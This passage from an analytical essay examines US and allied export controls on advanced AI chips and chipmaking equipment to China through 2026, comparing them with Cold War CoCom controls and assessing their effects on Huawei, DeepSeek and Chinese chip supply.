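China then did much of the restricting itself. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers were getting American licences, but deliveries remained negligible. Beijing admitted the first chips in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

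By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November it told investors, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. If the licences were meant as a reward, they were a weak one, because Beijing was trying to wean its companies off American chips even as those companies needed more computing power.

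### The November 2026 rule and the Trump–Xi talks

Huang went with Trump to Beijing in May 2026, when Trump met Xi there. In November, days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, BIS issued a rule on remote access, the renting of computing power in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

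Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it excludes qualifying American companies. And it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

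BIS (2026) said the measure was meant to stop the use of foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. By that description, it belongs with the 2023 and 2024 updates. Like them, it applies to Chinese companies regardless of what they do. Morrison Foerster describes the policy since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power these companies can get for both military and civilian AI.

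The rule is hard to reconcile with the H200 licences. The administration had approved direct sales to ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, and then restricted the same companies' use of American chips abroad. One possible defence is that Washington can tax the chips it sells but can't easily see how rented ones are used. A simpler explanation is disagreement inside the government. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over foreign chip sales, and according to the BIS announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

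Trump said he had told Xi about Huang's recent resignation, according to Diniar (2026), in *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok, Trump Akui Sempat Singgung Mundurnya Bos*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the new rule violated the two leaders' understandings. But on 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of the mineral ban. One Chinese scholar told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. The presidents are due to meet again in Florida in December.

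### Why the controls keep widening

Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons why a small yard grows, which they take from CoCom's history and apply to China. One is civil-military integration. Xi's policy of "military-civil fusion" opens the defence industry to civilian firms and encourages technology to flow in both directions, and Chinese companies must hand over information when the Communist Party demands it. This makes it easy to argue that almost any Chinese company could help the military. Marco Rubio, then a senator and now secretary of state, used this argument in 2024 to call for a presumption of denial on sales of critical technology to any Chinese buyer.

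The United States also adds Chinese organizations to the list over foreign-policy disputes and crises that have little to do with chips. In 2021 the Biden administration listed 34 Chinese institutes and firms for reasons that included helping Iran's military and supporting China's activities in the South China Sea. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the administration listed six aerospace companies. Lind and Mastanduno call that incident relatively minor and expect a serious one to bring many more restrictions.

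Domestic politics also encourages tougher controls. Republicans taunted Biden officials by claiming, accurately or not, that Trump had controlled more. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard," against pressure from the Pentagon, the armed forces and other agencies. The timing of the November 2026 rule suggests similar pressures, since it followed the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and reports about Huang's relationship with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation. Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back as chief executive, and analysts in The Star's *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift over China chip* (2026) expect his return to increase support for tighter controls in both parties.

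These reasons explain the Entity List better than they explain the chip rules. The updates of 2023, 2024 and 2026 look more like responses to substitution, a problem Mastanduno describes on the podcast. CoCom's members agreed to deny the Soviets supercomputers, and American officials then worried that Soviet engineers would link personal computers to do the same job. Chinese developers can likewise train a model on a larger number of weaker chips, though this takes more energy and money, so officials have to keep deciding which weaker chips to restrict as well.

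The loosening of 2025 and early 2026 is harder for Lind and Mastanduno's account to explain. Chinese firms were no less entangled with the army when Trump allowed sales of the H20 and the H200 to China. He overrode the many hawks in Congress to get a trade deal and because a chief executive he liked urged him to. Foreign policy can evidently narrow the controls as well as widen them, at least under a president who doesn't mind looking soft on chips.

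## Whether allied controls on China can hold and what they achieve

American law alone cannot keep advanced chipmaking out of China, because American companies don't make everything that chipmaking requires. Printing the finest circuits takes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Japanese firms make other essential equipment, South Korean firms lead the world in memory chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips. In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Allen and Goldston (2025) conclude that the success of the American strategy depends on what these allies do.

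### Cooperation then and now

Lind and Mastanduno think that the United States and its friends still hold most of the technology, and that this one condition is as favourable now as it was under CoCom. It may even be more favourable, because the United States, the Netherlands and Japan together make much of the advanced chipmaking equipment, whereas CoCom came to rely on seventeen members and several outsiders.

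The other conditions for allied cooperation are worse than they were under CoCom. Most CoCom members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba reinforced their sense of danger. Today's suppliers differ much more in how much they worry about China. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and is building up its own forces, but South Korea and Taiwan also fear provoking Beijing or being drawn into an American war. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese threat.

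The Dutch restricted their exports partly on security grounds, but American pressure probably mattered at least as much. In 2020 the Dutch defence ministry warned in a memo that selling this technology to China made it more likely that a NATO country would one day face advanced weapons. The memo also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from Washington, and a former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to limits only "under significant duress".

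Trade is the biggest difference. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the leading trade partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In 2022 about 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports went to customers in China, including companies such as Apple that assemble products there. Japan sold China about half of its chipmaking equipment in the first nine months of 2024. Beijing can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals, and it has warned South Korean firms not to supply American military contractors with goods containing Chinese rare earths. Because of this dependence, Washington has given TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep equipping their factories in China.

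There is also no standing committee like CoCom, so American officials bargain with one government at a time. The Dutch and Japanese announced controls in March 2023, five months after the American ones, but didn't enforce them until that summer and autumn. Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. Their imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. A committee whose members all acted on the same day would have prevented much of this stockpiling.

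### What allied law allows

Most allied export law follows lists that large groups of countries have agreed, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement's, and aims mainly to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Goldston examined what each government could do beyond those lists as of March 2025:

| Government | Extra controls on chipmaking equipment | Power to blacklist companies |
|---|---|---|
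| Netherlands | Yes, under an EU rule that allows national controls for public security | None, short of EU sanctions, which need unanimity |
| Japan | Yes, on 23 types of equipment from 2023, with more planned | Only over weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| South Korea | None, though a 2024 amendment may permit them | Only to apply UN sanctions |
| Taiwan | Yes, on 12 categories of equipment going to China | Yes, through its own entity list |

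No ally has anything like the foreign direct product rule, so allied firms can avoid their governments' controls by producing abroad. When Japan began requiring licences in 2019 for chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, Japanese firms legally moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. The Netherlands and Japan also did not adopt the restriction the United States had imposed in October 2022, which stopped its citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

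Reluctance seems to have slowed the Dutch and Japanese more than any lack of legal powers, since both eventually acted under laws they already had. Washington has tried to overcome that reluctance with a rule of its own. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any chip made with American tools, as practically all chips are. It exempted Dutch and Japanese suppliers, whose governments had pledged similar controls. South Korea had no equivalent controls, so the rule applied to its equipment and its high-bandwidth memory.

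### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress now want to make this pressure automatic. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

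ASML has the most to lose from the MATCH Act. It has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but it still sells some of its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines there, and the bill would restrict more of them. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

The Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Chinese Communist Party owns that outlet and has an interest in publicising the quarrel, but Jetten's complaint is consistent with his foreign ministry's earlier statement.

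The MATCH Act is closer to the bill that Senators Kem, Wherry and Malone proposed in 1951 than to the milder Battle Act, because it would give officials much less freedom to accept a partial concession from the Netherlands or Japan.

The Dutch could also fairly ask why ASML should give up sales while Nvidia has licences to sell the H200. American exceptions and wheat sales caused similar resentment in the CoCom era. Congress may reduce this inconsistency. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed tighter limits on chip sales for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is a generation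 ahead of the H200.

Compulsion might work better now than it did during the pipeline dispute. The analyst Emily Kilcrease, whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, told Congress that virtually no chip can be made without some American equipment or design software, so few companies could do without it. But compulsion would probably hurt American suppliers later, as foreign firms designed American parts out of their products. After Washington imposed strict controls on satellite technology, the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005.

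### A successor to CoCom

In 2022, Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, and the analyst Emily Weinstein proposed "CoCom's daughter", a formal regime in which technologically advanced democracies would coordinate controls on Russia, China and other authoritarian states. The joint response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had persuaded Wolf and Weinstein that such a regime was possible.

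The limits of the Wassenaar Arrangement are a good reason to create a new export control regime. Its members must agree unanimously to control a new item, and Russia is one of them. Even in good conditions, adding an item can take up to three years. A new regime could set common lists, start controls in all member countries at once and make it easier for cautious governments to justify joining in. It might also solve a legal problem in South Korea, where until 2024 the law tied controls to lists agreed by the major multilateral regimes.

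Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal regime because it would force governments to choose between Washington and Beijing. Many governments hesitated to take sides openly even in 1949, when they had far less trade to lose. South Korea might refuse to join, and the United States would then be tempted to punish it. Lind and Mastanduno also object that Wolf and Weinstein want the regime to cover human rights abuses and supply chains, which would repeat the American habit of using CoCom for other disputes.

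This objection is convincing against a broad, public alliance aimed at China, but less convincing against a small committee that is as informal as CoCom was and limited to chipmaking equipment. The Dutch and Japanese already insist that their controls single out no country, and South Korea's 2024 amendment seems to allow cooperation among a smaller group.

### What CoCom denied the Soviet Union

Even a solid coalition would be worth little if denying technology to its target achieved nothing. Galeev and Sastry write of CoCom in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", although they later call its results mixed. It counts in CoCom's favour that the Soviet Union never produced a computer company that could compete abroad, and that Soviet computers rarely sold even elsewhere in the Eastern bloc. Philip Hanson, who wrote a major study of Soviet technology imports,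 concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

Estimates of the controls' effect are shaky. The Pentagon used documents from a KGB source to calculate that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. That is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate that the lead in electronics was already only two to five years in 1978. Both estimates also came from the department that most wanted controls, which could use a large lead as evidence that they worked or a shrinking lead as a reason to tighten them.

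Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to the Soviet economy. Moscow obtained much Western technology, but factory managers had production quotas to meet and little reason to risk missing them by trying something new. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, Western technology had advanced. Managers at one chemical plant made their British supplier change the instruction "open valve A" to specify turning the valve three times counterclockwise with both hands. Galeev and Sastry found evidence of similar waste in the Soviet archives. A truck plant, military factories, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer.

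If the Soviet Union wasted much of what it got, CoCom deserves less credit for the gap. But denial may have made the waste worse, because a smuggler can't easily provide the training, spare parts and repairs that a factory can get when it buys a machine openly. The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale, which helped Soviet submarines greatly, did come with support, as the suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site for two years.

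China is much better at using what it acquires than the Soviet Union was. Its firms compete abroad, hire engineers from ASML and TSMC, and supply about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and lithium-ion batteries. This is good evidence that China won't fail as the Soviet Union did, but it is weaker evidence about chips, because China's solar industry could draw freely on foreign expertise and capital. Chinese companies and local governments have also wasted some of their AI chips by stockpiling them inefficiently.

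### Huawei and DeepSeek

In 2020 TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei to comply with American rules. Huawei's revenue fell 23 percent between 2019 and 2021, and for a time it left the consumer smartphone business. In 2023 it released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC. (The number is a label for a chip generation, and lower is more advanced.) Lind and Mastanduno treat this as evidence that China can adapt. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used older DUV machines, which Chinese firms had bought in bulk before the allies restricted them.

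It was a real achievement, but SMIC still trailed TSMC. In 2025, Lind and Mastanduno put SMIC at 5 nanometres and TSMC at 3, with a much smaller share of SMIC's chips usable. Some of Huawei's progress also came from Taiwan. Allen and Goldston report that a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip found components made by TSMC, which had been supplying a Chinese design firm that passed chips on to Huawei. Galeev and Sastry say TSMC may have made millions of controlled AI chips for Huawei. To that extent, Huawei's comeback was due more to poor enforcement than to Chinese manufacturing skill.

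DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, caused a bigger shock in January 2025. Experts judged that its R1 model rivalled OpenAI's, although DeepSeek had used far fewer and weaker chips. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, and *The Economist* wrote that DeepSeek had "laid waste" to years of American policy.

But the chips were legal when Nvidia sold them. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a version for China that Washington didn't restrict until October 2023, and it reportedly trained an earlier model on chips stockpiled before the first controls. R1 showed what talented engineers could do with hardware that the early rules allowed, but it is weak evidence of how they would manage without it. Chip controls also don't prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A model that relied heavily on the outputs of an American one is poor evidence that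 its developer could have reached the same level alone.

R1 does count against the more ambitious view that the controls can keep China from catching up in AI. In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that America was a couple of years ahead and would not let China catch up. DeepSeek came close with R1 about a year later. A lead in chips evidently doesn't guarantee an equally long lead in models, because developers short of chips can write more efficient software.

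Smuggling accounts for only part of China's supply of AI chips. Journalists traced about $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in the first months after the second Trump administration tightened controls. The total smuggled was probably higher, but Chinese firms had legally ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024.

On this evidence, the controls slow China rather than stop it. One expert estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 of Nvidia's better H100s. In 2026 Chinese companies were still renting so much computing power abroad that Washington moved to restrict the rentals, which suggests they could not get enough at home. Lind and Mastanduno argue that a rival can be dangerous without catching up, as the Soviet Union was for decades. They are right, but a few years' delay could still be valuable to a government that only wants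 to stay ahead.

### Controls on chips and controls on tools

Lind and Mastanduno also suggest that the controls may speed up China's progress in the long run, because scarcity forces its companies to innovate. History partly supports them, since China began its drive for self-sufficiency in earnest after the American ban on ZTE in 2018, with stockpiling and huge subsidies. But the drive began four years before the broad chip controls, so lifting those controls now would probably not end it.

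James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, argues in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* (2023) that allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment had set China back years, while restrictions on chips only encouraged it to build its own industry. Companies make chips by the billion, so sales are hard to police, and buyers can often make do with older ones. He would let China buy chips but not the means of making them.

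This is similar to the Bucy Report's advice to guard know-how more closely than products, and it has the advantage that allies would police a few large machines instead of countless small parts. But Lewis dismissed the worry about AI chips as a misunderstanding of the technology, which looks wrong now that developers compete so hard for computing power. The H200 has also partly tested his advice, with discouraging results, since Beijing held up many of the chips Washington had licensed. Chinese companies may prefer American chips, as Lewis says, but their government seems willing to accept a shortage to protect its own chipmakers.

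One of his own examples also suggests that whether controls cover chips or chipmaking tools matters less than whether foreign competitors can still sell. He writes that after the Toshiba affair, the United States controlled its machine tool makers so tightly that most of them went out of business, and it came to depend on foreign suppliers. Those controls also covered production equipment, but they didn't stop foreign competitors from selling it.
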